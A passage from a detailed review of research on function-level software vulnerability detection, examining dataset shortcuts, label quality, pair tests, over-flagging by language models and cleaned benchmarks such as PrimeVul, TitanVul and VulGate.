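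Their figures don't really support that conclusion. The published error rates imply that about 48% of the test functions were vulnerable in the first case and 41% in the second, and F1 falls when vulnerable functions are rarer. The table compares the average results with those of a detector that flags 80% of functions at random.

| | Both sites in one function | Sites in different functions |
|---|---|---|
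| Vulnerable functions flagged | 81% | 78% |
| Functions counted as harmless that were flagged | 81% | 76% |
| Average F1 of the five detectors | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| F1 from flagging 80% at random | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The random detector got the same F1 in both cases. The five detectors could barely tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones even when the repair and the harm were in the same place, so the test can't show how much harder the task is when they are in different places. F1 was even lower (0.43 and 0.32) when the goal was to flag the function containing the trigger site, but such functions were also a smaller share of the test.

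### Flaws that the code does not explain

Adding more code doesn't always settle the question either. *Mono* describes an attempt to explain 5,573 CVEs from MegaVul, a dataset of fixes to C, C++ and Java code. One language model, Qwen3-32B, tried to trace the cause of each flaw and listed any missing code it needed, such as a callee or the place where a variable got its value. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, turned these lists into repository searches. The process ran for at most eight rounds.

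The models explained 4,467 CVEs, and in 89% of these the cause involved code outside the repaired function. The other 11% seem self-contained, whereas Risse and colleagues found no such cases. The difference may be partly because the models were given the fix. Explaining a flaw within one function when the repair is known doesn't mean the flaw could be found from the original function alone.

The models failed on the other 1,106 CVEs, or 19.85%. The researchers examined 100 of these failures by hand and judged 84 undecidable, meaning that the available code was not enough to establish why the old version was vulnerable. If the same share holds for all the failures, 16.7% of the CVEs are undecidable.

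A third of the undecidable cases depended on how the system behaves when it runs. One fix caught an error that would otherwise have made a system restart endlessly, although the old code followed normal Java practice. A quarter involved the application's own logic, including unwritten rules. One program gave service accounts made-up email addresses, which looks harmless unless the reader knows that such accounts shouldn't have any. About a tenth required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a particular bit in a network device.

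One in six is a rough estimate of how often the available context is not enough to decide a case. Almost a tenth of the undecidable cases were optimisations or new features that had received a CVE, which is a labelling problem. *Mono* also acknowledges that some failures reflect the limits of the models. In one case, a vague hint in the CVE description misled the models, and they needed only two rounds once the researchers removed it. The stronger models of 2026 would probably explain more of these flaws, but they could not explain a flaw that depends on a rule absent from the code.

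### Does uncertainty make the question useless?

A classifier can be useful without giving certain answers. Suppose that functions that copy data without checking its length are vulnerable in 20% of the programs where they appear, and functions that only set a flag are vulnerable in 0.1%. No classifier could label them all correctly, but one that ranked the copying functions first would save a reviewer a lot of reading. The function-level question would then be reasonable, but its answer should be a probability instead of a yes or no.

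The argument against function-level detection therefore succeeds only if a function's text also contains little evidence about risk. Some support for this comes from Risse and colleagues, who found a dangerous context for all 151 vulnerable functions but also for 91% of the secure ones. So knowing that a function could fail in some context multiplies the odds that it is vulnerable by only about 1.1. If 5% of functions are vulnerable, the probability rises to just 5.5%.

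A good ranking would have to estimate how likely the dangerous context is. A function's name and argument types may provide clues by suggesting that it handles data from outside. Risse and colleagues would probably reply that nobody has shown that detectors use such clues. They see no evidence that existing techniques can identify vulnerabilities in single functions, and found that a model given only word counts came close to the best published scores on two of the three datasets. This is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that ranking functions by risk is impossible.

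The study's result depends much more on how strictly the reviewers judged each case than on the small sample size. If even 2% of the real flaws in these datasets were self-contained, a random sample of 151 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

The choice of language is a more serious limit, since the three datasets are mostly C code. C lets a function receive almost any pointer and does not check array bounds, so a function's safety depends heavily on its callers. A hard-coded password, by contrast, might be recognisable from one function in any language. Memory leaks may be a partial exception even in C. Le and colleagues report them to developers even when they are latent, because a leak is very rarely the caller's fault. Risse and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to other languages or datasets, and they published their sample so that others can repeat the work.

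A different objection to the figure of 82 out of 90 is that "some context would make it vulnerable" is a very weak condition. Many C functions crash if they receive a null pointer, including `deref`, which Le and colleagues use as an example of a function not worth reporting. A crash in an invented program also isn't a security problem in the real program.

Risse and colleagues could answer that they looked for reasonable contexts and never claimed these functions were flawed, only that the text can't rule out a flaw. One plausible bad caller is enough to show that. This is correct, but it sets a standard of near certainty that developers don't apply. A reviewer who noticed that nothing checks `num_splits` might well ask for a check without reading any of the callers.

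The argument is therefore a good objection to the assumption that a function's text determines a yes-or-no label, but a much weaker objection to a detector that estimates risk or states the conditions under which a function would fail.

### What to ask instead

Risse and colleagues propose several replacements for the function-level question. The simplest is to let a detector abstain when the function doesn't contain enough information. Based on their findings, such a detector would have to abstain on all 151 vulnerable functions and 82 of the 90 secure ones, so it could classify at most eight functions, all as secure.

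Another option is to classify something other than a function. Single lines are likely to have the same problem. Whole files may have less of it, but learning that a file is vulnerable is less useful to whoever has to fix it. A program slice, which collects the statements from several functions that affect one operation, could include all the necessary context. But someone must first choose a suspicious operation to build the slice around, and that choice is part of finding the flaw.

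A detector could also judge each function with access to the entire repository. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul all record the fixing commits, so researchers could recover the surrounding code for their existing examples. Risse and colleagues warn that adding this context might not fix the benchmarks. Detectors that ignore context already score well on them, so a high score would not show that a detector had used the extra code.

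Their remaining proposals drop the yes-or-no answer. A model could write a complete program in which the function is exploitable, and someone could then compare that program with the real one. For `ResizeOutputTensors`, the program would pass zero as `num_splits`. It would express conditions similar to those that Pulse-X records, but as code that a person can run.

The most demanding task is to prove the flaw by producing a test case that exploits it in the real program. A successful test case shows that the context needed for that flaw exists. But reference examples are scarce. Nong and colleagues cite a finding that 78.9% of CVEs have no publicly available proof of concept.

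*Mizzle* (2026) uses incorrectness logic, the kind of logic behind Pulse-X, to prove mathematically that bugs reported by language models are real. It certifies individual reports because nobody can prove that a language model will never raise a false alarm. The method covers a large part of the OCaml 5 language, including concurrent programs, but not the C code that makes up most of the function datasets.

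## The view that high scores reward shortcuts and over-flagging

If a function's text is rarely enough to determine whether it is vulnerable, detectors with F1 scores as high as 0.96 must be getting many of their answers some other way. They may rely on shortcuts, features that predict the label in a dataset without being the cause of the flaw. They may also flag many functions as vulnerable, which can be enough to get a respectable F1. This matters mainly when about half of the test functions are vulnerable.

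### Word counts alone

Risse and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training a classifier whose only input was how often each word appeared in a function. Word counts might show that functions containing a copy operation are often labelled vulnerable, but they can't show whether a length check comes before the copy. The classifier used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

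The table compares its F1 with the best published results. The last column is the F1 from flagging every function. That gives a recall of 1 and a precision of s, the share of functions labelled vulnerable, so F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 (DeepDFA with UniXcoder) | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 (SNOPY) | 0.63 |
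| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 (CodeT5 Small) | 0.10 |

On BigVul, vocabulary alone comes within 0.10 of the best detector, so the words in a function must be closely related to its label. The experiment doesn't identify which words matter, but they could include names peculiar to one heavily represented project, such as Chromium.

The Devign result is harder to interpret, though it looks just as damaging. Both scores are close to what a detector would get by flagging every function, so accuracy is more informative. A classifier based on word counts reached 63% accuracy and the best published detector reached 68%, while calling every function safe would give about 54%. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier did barely better than flagging everything. DiverseVul may contain fewer shortcuts, or its shortcuts may not show up in word counts.

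The experiment shows that a classifier can score 0.86 on BigVul without detecting vulnerabilities, but it doesn't prove that the published detectors work this way. Risse and colleagues acknowledge this, since two classifiers can get similar scores from different features. Their case against the published detectors is partly that if a function's text doesn't contain enough information to decide whether it is vulnerable, a high score must come from something else. This argument relies on their finding that all 151 real flaws depended on context.

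Some shortcuts are obvious. Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra (2026) point out that function names in the synthetic dataset Juliet can include the word "bad". Their tool for comparing detectors under the same conditions, *VulnBench*, can replace the names so that a model can't use them to identify vulnerable functions.

### Copies and later code

A detector can also score well by memorizing functions in its training data. Ding and colleagues measured the share of vulnerable test functions that also appeared in the training data, ignoring differences in spacing. It was 12.7% for BigVul, 18.9% for CVEfixes (another dataset built from fixing commits), and 0.6% for Devign. DiverseVul still had 3.3% after its builders removed duplicates, mainly because they had treated copies with different spacing as different functions.

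Exact copies alone can't explain BigVul's high scores. A detector that recognised every copied function and flagged nothing else would have a recall of 0.127 and a precision of at most 1.00, for an F1 of at most 0.23. But the count of exact copies leaves out near-copies, such as the same function with one variable renamed.

Most researchers also split their data at random, so a model can train on code written later than the code it is tested on. Ding and colleagues call this "time travel". The training set can then contain the repaired version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set, whereas in real use nobody would have written the fix yet. Random splitting can also separate functions changed in the same commit. In one Devign example, a commit fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and those functions were divided between the training and test sets.

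For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed copies that differed only in spacing and sorted the commits by date. The oldest 80% went into the training set, the next 10% into a validation set for tuning, and the newest 10% into the test set. Functions from the same commit stayed in the same set.

### PrimeVul's results in 2024

PrimeVul introduced two measures. One is the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. A lower score is better. The idea is that developers will tolerate only a limited number of false alarms, so a detector should be judged on what it catches within that limit.

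The pair test shows a detector a vulnerable function and its repaired version, each on its own. There are four possible outcomes:

- Pair-correct: it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.
- Both flagged.
- Both cleared.
- Reversed: it clears the vulnerable version and flags the repaired one.

The two versions of a function in each PrimeVul pair share at least 80% of their text, so general features such as the project or the function's topic are little help in telling them apart.

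StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, shows how much the results changed.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | VD-S | Pair-correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.683 | 69.1% | 35.2% | 42.0% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.031 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 97.7% | 0.5% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.181 | 89.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |

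StarCoder2's F1 fell from 0.683 on BigVul to 0.031 on PrimeVul, and training on PrimeVul raised it only to 0.181. After this training, the model still missed almost nine in ten flaws under the VD-S limit, which caps the false-positive rate at 0.5%. The test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so the model would have caught about 72 flaws while raising up to 126 false alarms.

CodeBERT also did poorly on the older BigVul dataset when measured by VD-S. Its F1 was 0.63, but it missed 82% of the flaws when its false-positive rate was limited to 0.5%.

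This fall has several causes. Ding and colleagues made four changes at once in PrimeVul: more accurate labels, no exact copies, a split by date and a smaller share of vulnerable functions. The drop to 0.031 also includes the effect of training on one dataset and testing on another. Retraining removes that effect and leaves a drop from 0.683 to 0.181.

The lower share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul probably accounts for only a small part of the gap between StarCoder2's F1 scores on BigVul and PrimeVul. If its precision and recall on BigVul were equal, and its miss rate and false positive rate stayed the same on PrimeVul, its F1 would drop only to about 0.6. Separating the effects of labels, copies and dates would require changing one of them at a time.

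Ding and colleagues also tried to improve the detectors by changing their training. One technique pushed a model's internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions further apart. It raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.21 to 0.24, but VD-S got slightly worse, rising from 89.2% to 90.5%. The share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions rose from 12% to 16%, while pair-correct rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Much of the F1 gain therefore seems to have come from flagging more functions.

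They also tested GPT-4 on the pairs, without training it on the dataset. When asked to reason step by step, it got 12.9% of pairs right, flagged both versions in 54.3% and reversed 8.3%. It got more pairs right than it reversed, by 4.6 percentage points, so it had at least a slight ability to tell the versions apart. They concluded that it did no better than chance because random guessing got 22.7% of pairs right, but that comparison is misleading because random guessing also reversed 24.7%.

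### Longer functions look more dangerous

In *Mitigating fix reversal* (November 2026), Bian, Li and colleagues identified function length as a shortcut that survives PrimeVul's stricter construction. They divided the dataset's training functions into five groups by length and found that 0.27% of functions in the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest.

They then ranked the test functions by length alone and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 for random guessing).

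| Method | AUROC | AUROC among functions of similar length | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.813 | 0.502 | 0.21 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.848 | 0.647 | 0.27 |
| CodeBERT | 0.836 | 0.670 | 0.22 |

A rule that doesn't use the code's content does nearly as well as CodeBERT. Word counts do better than CodeBERT on both overall measures, so BigVul's wrong labels and duplicates don't fully explain the finding about its vocabulary. CodeBERT has a small advantage among functions of similar length, which suggests that it has learned something beyond length, but not much more than word counts capture.

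Length is a reasonable signal because a longer function has more places for a mistake, but it is misleading when a function is repaired, because most repairs add code. The fix for `parse_record` adds a line, and the repaired version is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. A detector that relies on length will rate those functions as more dangerous after the repair.

Bian and colleagues found this in all four of the standard models they trained. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 42% to 46% of the 564 test pairs. When the fix made the function more than 15% longer, the figure for CodeBERT dropped to 26%.

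For example, a function in the operating system SerenityOS that reads ZIP archives failed to check some lengths and could read past the end of a buffer. CodeBERT classified this version as safe and the repaired one as vulnerable. The researchers then added wordless comments to the vulnerable version, in place of the fix and of the same length. CodeBERT now classified it as vulnerable, although comments don't affect what a program does.

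They repeated the test on 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. Before padding, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in 12% of them. Adding enough comments to make the vulnerable version longer than the fixed one raised this to 91%. Across four kinds of padding, including unused variables, padding alone increased CodeBERT's score in roughly 85% to 98% of pairs.

It is less clear whether CodeBERT recognises the fix once length is equal. CodeBERT ranked 83% of the equal-length pairs correctly when the padding came from real comments, but only 28% when it was rows of hyphens. The model responds to the padding as well as to the fix, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the fix.

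F1 barely reflects whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. On BigVul, CodeBERT rated the vulnerable version as more dangerous in 60.2% of pairs. Bian and colleagues then removed the repaired versions from its training data and made vulnerability more closely related to function length. The retrained model ranked only 45.3% of pairs correctly, but its F1 stayed at 0.57. On PrimeVul, their own method for reducing the influence of length raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 41.9% to 59.4%, while F1 fell from 0.225 to 0.193. Someone choosing between the two PrimeVul models by F1 would pick the one that ranks fewer pairs correctly.

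### A score that depends on the number of alarms

A trained detector usually gives each function a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 by default. Norton and colleagues instead chose the threshold on validation data for several language models on eight datasets. This raised F1 for every combination of model and dataset, by a median of 0.082 and a maximum of 0.542. *It turns out that ML-based Vulnerability Detection is not solved at all* (Norton, 2026) extended the comparison to seven models and twelve datasets. F1 improved in 96.7% of experiments, and the average gain for models trained in the standard way was 0.148. That is more than researchers typically gain from a new model design, even though changing the threshold leaves the model unchanged and affects only how many functions it flags.

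Models such as GPT-5.2 usually write a verdict and have no threshold to adjust, but they differ greatly in how readily they call a function vulnerable. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, September 2026) studied how this affects the models' scores.

They compared each model with a null model that flags every function with the same probability p, without looking at it. On a set of pairs, half of the functions are vulnerable. The null model's precision is therefore 0.5 on average, and its recall is p. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives:

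F1 = 2 × 0.5 × p / (0.5 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

To get a pair right, the null model must flag the vulnerable version, with probability p, and clear the repaired one, with probability 1 − p. The outcomes of a pair are therefore:

- pair-correct: p(1 − p)
- reversed: p(1 − p)
- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²

On a balanced test, a null model that flags each function with probability p = 0.5 has an F1 of 1 / 2 = 0.50 and a pair-correct score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If p = 1, the model flags every function. F1 rises to 2 / 3 = 0.67, but pair-correct falls to zero because the model never clears a repaired function. Flagging every function is therefore the best way to get a high F1 on this test without any knowledge of security.

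Even a coin toss scores 0.25 on pair-correct, so Cichoń and Dmitruk also report a net score, which is pair-correct minus reversed. The null model's net score averages zero for any p, so a positive score means that the model being tested responds to the difference between the versions.

They tested 68 models. Seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, ran on five published sets of pairs and on a new set. The other 61, open models with 1.5 billion to 36 billion parameters, ran only on the new set. The new set contains 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions, and most models ran on a sample of 1,000. Half of that sample came from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the code. Every model received the same instructions and judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

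| Model | F1 | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score (points) | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Null model, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 81.9% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 53.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
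| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 44.3% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.524 | 10.2% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 41.1% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven main models, 0.67, but got only 11% of pairs right. It flagged 88% of the functions as vulnerable. A null model that flagged functions at random with probability 0.88 would have an F1 of 0.64 and get 11% of pairs right, almost the same as GPT-5.2.

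GPT-5.2 was doing more than guessing, however. The null model would reverse about 11% of pairs, whereas GPT-5.2 reversed only 2%. It gave the two versions different answers in 130 of the 1,000 pairs and was right in 111 of those. It can recognise some fixes, but because it flags nearly everything, neither score shows this ability.

The same pattern appeared across the 42 combinations of seven models and six sets of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank results in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but its correlation with pair-correct was only 0.16, and the uncertainty range included zero. Qwen3-Coder had the lowest F1 on all six sets but beat GPT-5.2 on pair-correct on three of them.

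For 37 of the 68 models, the net score could not be distinguished from zero. But the null model does not fully describe these models, because most of them tend to give both versions the same answer. At its overall flag rate, Claude Opus 4.8 would have flagged both versions in about 40% of pairs if it had judged them independently, but it flagged both in 53%. For 64 of the 68 models, the two answers agreed more often than independent judgements would, and three of the other four flagged practically everything. The models therefore do react to the code, but mostly to the parts that the fix leaves unchanged.

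Other details of the test made less difference. Using another language model to interpret the answers, instead of reading a fixed verdict line, changed pair-correct by a median of 0.001. Allowing GPT-5.2 to write up to 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 1,024 raised it by 0.02, which could be due to chance. By contrast, reporting F1 instead of pair-correct raised the reported score by 0.29 to 0.59.

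Published results contain the same discrepancy. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a test in which GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 but got 1% of pairs right. In another, LineVul had an F1 of 0.64 and got 2% of pairs right, and a baseline that called every function vulnerable had the highest F1 in the table.

Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) found similar tendencies in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, which used 417 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from the Linux kernel. They subtracted each model's accuracy on repaired code from its accuracy on vulnerable code. The differences ranged from −85.5 to +94.8 percentage points, so some models cleared almost everything and others flagged almost everything. The best detection score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on five vulnerability datasets changed how often the models flagged code but did little to help them distinguish vulnerable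 code from repaired code.

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported higher accuracy on functions from PrimeVul, with 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 67.3% for GPT-5, although many of the 26 models tested were close to 50%. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model can recognize that a repaired function is no longer vulnerable, because the model may only be separating vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, which are usually shorter.

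Over-flagging and shortcuts explain different scores. Flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.67 on balanced pairs but only 0.09 on BigVul, so over-flagging can't explain the F1 of 0.96 on BigVul. A high score there requires features that predict the labels. Most such features are the same in both versions of a pair, but a model may still get a high F1 on pairs just by flagging most functions.

### Is the pair test fair?

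A low pair-correct score is good evidence against a detector only if the function contains enough information to determine the right answers, and in many pairs it may not. Zibaeirad and Vieira give the example of CVE-2024-41010, a flaw in which the Linux kernel could use memory after releasing it. The function `ingress_init` marked an entry as active with a yes-or-no value, but the kernel needed a count because several parts of it could be using the entry at once. The type of that value is defined in another file, so a reader who sees only `ingress_init` has no reason to flag the unpatched version.

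Risse and colleagues' audit suggests that such cases are common. Ding and colleagues, who introduced the PrimeVul pair test, say that asking about a single function may be "an impossible question". Giving both versions of a function the same answer could then be a sensible response to missing information. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, so it's unclear what a good score would be.

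Missing context probably isn't the whole explanation. Zibaeirad and Vieira's samples included related functions and type definitions where the fix involved them, and their models still scored close to chance. Most of those models were small, though, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

Another response is to choose fairer pairs. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) describes a benchmark limited to pairs whose fix a reader can understand from the function alone. A language model filters the candidates, and people check the ones that remain. This filtering and checking removes many of the unfair pairs, but a detector that sees one version at a time might still be unable to decide some of the remaining ones.

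Ranking the two versions of a function is a fairer test than labelling them. `ResizeOutputTensors` alone doesn't show whether a caller will ever pass zero, but a version that rejects zero is no more likely to crash there than one that doesn't. A detector that accounted for the check should usually give the repaired version a lower score, even if it couldn't determine whether either version was vulnerable. The four models that Bian and colleagues trained failed this easier test on most pairs. Missing context can't explain that failure when the fix is a check included in the detector's input. The text does contain some usable information, since Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked pairs much more accurately from the models' internal activations than from their verdicts.

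However, ranking tests can also reward a shortcut. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's set, the repaired version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that always picks the shorter version as vulnerable would rank those pairs correctly. A detector trained on pairs could learn that rule instead of what the added code does. When Bian and colleagues gave pair training more weight, the share of correctly ranked pairs rose from 59.4% to 64.3%, but the detector became worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones of similar length.

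A detector can also reach the right verdict through incorrect reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) compared language models' explanations with the actual flaws and found this in 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%). Pair-correct can therefore overstate a model's understanding as well as understate it.

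## The view that the function is still a useful unit

Defenders of function-level classification can accept most of these objections and still argue that the objections concern how researchers have built and scored the task, and that judging one function at a time is still worthwhile.

### Cleaner training data

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* provides the best evidence that better data helps. It introduced a training dataset, TitanVul, and a separate test set, BenchVul. The researchers began with 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from seven public datasets. They removed duplicates and pairs whose two versions were identical, which left 100,736. Most of the discarded pairs came from BigVul, where 94% had identical versions.

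Three language-model agents then checked each remaining pair. An "auditor" decided whether the change fixed a vulnerability, a "critic" looked for mistakes in the auditor's reasoning, and a third agent weighed both views and scored the pair from 0 to 3. In one case, the auditor accepted a change as the fix for a use-after-free flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The critic objected that the change only converted a variable's type and couldn't prevent one, and the third agent rated the pair unclear. The final dataset has 38,548 pairs. Six researchers checked 400 of them and judged 94% to be genuine fixes.

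BenchVul covers 21 types of weakness from a list of the 25 most dangerous, with 50 vulnerable functions of each type and their repaired versions. Reviewers accepted a function only if they could understand its flaw without other code. They found 190 suitable functions in real projects, so language models wrote the other 860. The researchers removed from TitanVul any function that appeared in BenchVul.

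The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open code model, after training on different datasets. Guessing would score 0.50. The "own test set" contains newer functions from the same dataset as the training data.

| Training data | Own test set | BenchVul, real functions | BenchVul, synthetic functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.703 | 0.493 | 0.524 |
| DiverseVul | 0.538 | 0.654 | 0.720 |
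| CleanVul | 0.569 | 0.790 | 0.754 |
| CVEfixes | 0.518 | 0.837 | 0.702 |
| TitanVul | 0.590 | 0.881 | 0.785 |

An accuracy of 0.88 on real functions the model has never seen is a strong result. It shows that a small model can tell some vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, and that it learns almost none of this ability from training on BigVul. Adding synthetic examples to TitanVul raised accuracy to 0.93.

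But the 190 real functions are unusual because none has a memory-safety flaw, the kind that dominates BigVul and PrimeVul. SQL injection, command injection or cross-site scripting appears in 149 of them, and most of the rest have similar flaws in handling untrusted input. The researchers wanted 50 real examples of every type, so they apparently found no memory-safety flaw that met their standard. This fits Risse and colleagues' finding that all 151 real flaws in their mostly C sample depended on context. A database query built by joining strings looks unsafe whoever calls the function, but a missing length check may be harmless if the caller has already checked the length.

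The types of flaw in the training data also seem to matter more than clean labels. Earlier audits found that 52% of CVEfixes' labels are valid, compared with 86% of PrimeVul's. Yet the model scored 0.837 on the real functions after training on CVEfixes and 0.545 after training on PrimeVul. CVEfixes contains many web and SQL injection flaws, so it resembles the test more closely.

On newer functions from TitanVul itself, accuracy was only 0.59. Wrong labels can't explain this if 94% of the pairs are genuine. The cleaning process checked whether each change fixed a vulnerability, but not whether the function alone revealed it. Better data therefore seems to be enough to detect self-contained flaws, but not the full range of flaws that developers fix.

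BenchVul doesn't resemble a real codebase either, because half its functions are vulnerable and every safe function is a repaired version of a vulnerable one. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) includes a test set built to preserve a more realistic imbalance. About 2% of its functions are vulnerable (147 of 7,095 from Chromium and 116 of 6,231 from Linux). At that rate, if a detector missed 12% of vulnerable functions and flagged 12% of safe ones, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The real proportion could be higher, since most ordinary functions are probably easier to recognize as safe than repaired ones.

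### A second cleaned dataset

*Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) reports even better results. Its dataset, VulGate, combines ten earlier collections with newly gathered flaws and has 236,663 functions, about half of them vulnerable. It includes many safe functions that closely resemble vulnerable ones, so that a model can't rely on the general topic of the code. UniXcoder-Base-Nine, a version of UniXcoder with extra training on C and C++, reached an F1 of 0.89 on both VulGate's test set and functions from PrimeVul.

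Safdar and colleagues call this a breakthrough because Ding and colleagues' UniXcoder had an F1 of only 0.21 on PrimeVul. The comparison is misleading because most of the apparent improvement comes from the balance of the test set. Safdar and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Given its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.91, their model must have flagged about 14% of the safe functions as vulnerable. With the same error rates on PrimeVul's original test set, where fewer than 3% of functions are vulnerable, its precision would be 0.15 and its F1 about 0.26.

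The contents of the test are also in some doubt. It had 7,422 vulnerable functions, but Safdar and colleagues count only 6,968 in all of PrimeVul. They say they removed any overlap with their training data, which is hard to do thoroughly because VulGate draws on PrimeVul and several of the datasets that PrimeVul merges. Near-copies are a particular problem. When Ouchebara and Dupont split their own C and C++ data at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-duplicate in the training set, and 16% still did when all functions from a commit were kept in the same set.

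The same models did worse on 300 functions, half of them vulnerable, that Claude wrote and security experts checked. UniXcoder-Base-Nine found 50% of the flaws and CodeBERT only 10%. VulGate may well be better training data than BigVul, but these results don't show that training on it solves the problem of detecting vulnerabilities in unfamiliar code.

### Information that the verdicts leave out

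A model's answer may not reflect everything it has extracted from a function. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers while the model itself stays unchanged. It computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights learned from labelled examples. If the probe can separate vulnerable functions from repaired ones, the activations contain information related to the label, whatever the model writes.

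Cichoń and Dmitruk, whose pair tests found that most models gave both versions the same verdict, trained such probes on 1,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over each function and always tested a probe on projects absent from its training data. They counted a pair as correct if the vulnerable version got the higher score. For six models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The same models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, with ties counted as half, and the probability they assigned to answering "yes" did no better than chance.

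Length could explain much of this, because the shorter version is usually the vulnerable one. But among 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, the median probe across 67 models ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on weighted word counts. The text therefore contains a signal that the verdicts don't reflect, and neither length nor vocabulary fully accounts for it.

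The probes may still be relying on a shortcut. On the 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the median probe scored only 0.55. The probes seem to respond to code that fixes typically add, such as a check for a null pointer. Recognising a missing check is part of finding vulnerabilities, but a probe could also learn that functions with more checks are usually the repaired ones, whether or not the checks protect anything. Adding useless checks to vulnerable functions would help to distinguish these explanations. The probes also performed about equally well on all 67 models, even though the models' verdicts differed widely, which is another reason to suspect a shortcut.

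Cichoń and Dmitruk caution that they did not test whether changing the activations along the probe's direction would change a model's verdict, so the model may not use this information. They also measured only ranking within pairs. Someone reviewing new code has one version of each function and needs to know whether its score is high enough to worry about, which is harder.

### Testing a single judgement

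Another defence is that small, self-contained tests measure whether a model understands code, while results from tests of agents also depend on search, tools and repeated attempts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes this argument for its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026. AWS's *The state of AI for security* reports that the benchmark contains 14,822 code samples in 16 languages, and that 9,695 of the samples count towards the score. A model sees each sample once and must decide whether it is vulnerable.

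In 6,988 of the scored samples, the vulnerable and safe variants differ by a subtle fix. For example, a web application may pass a user's input to a database in a way that looks like SQL injection, but a safe query method prevents the attack. In the other 2,707 samples, which are "environment-gated", the code is the same in both variants, and the surrounding system determines whether an attack works. For example, a network rule might block the connection that an attacker needs.

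AWS generated the samples, tried them on leading models and made them harder, discarding any that a model answered easily. Several reviewers then checked each label without seeing one another's conclusions or the original reasoning. If they couldn't agree, AWS moved the sample to the unscored pool instead of changing its label. People reviewed 100 random scored samples and found no wrong labels, although the error rate across all scored samples could still be as high as about 3%.

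The benchmark used two prompts, one for a direct verdict and one for proof of an exploit. The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof of exploit | Flaws missed, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
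| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, eleven of the twelve models flagged at least 74% of the safe code, while Claude Opus 5 flagged 41.5%. AWS considers keeping both kinds of error below 10% the minimum for production use, and no model did so with either prompt. The error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary code, because AWS kept the samples that had fooled models.

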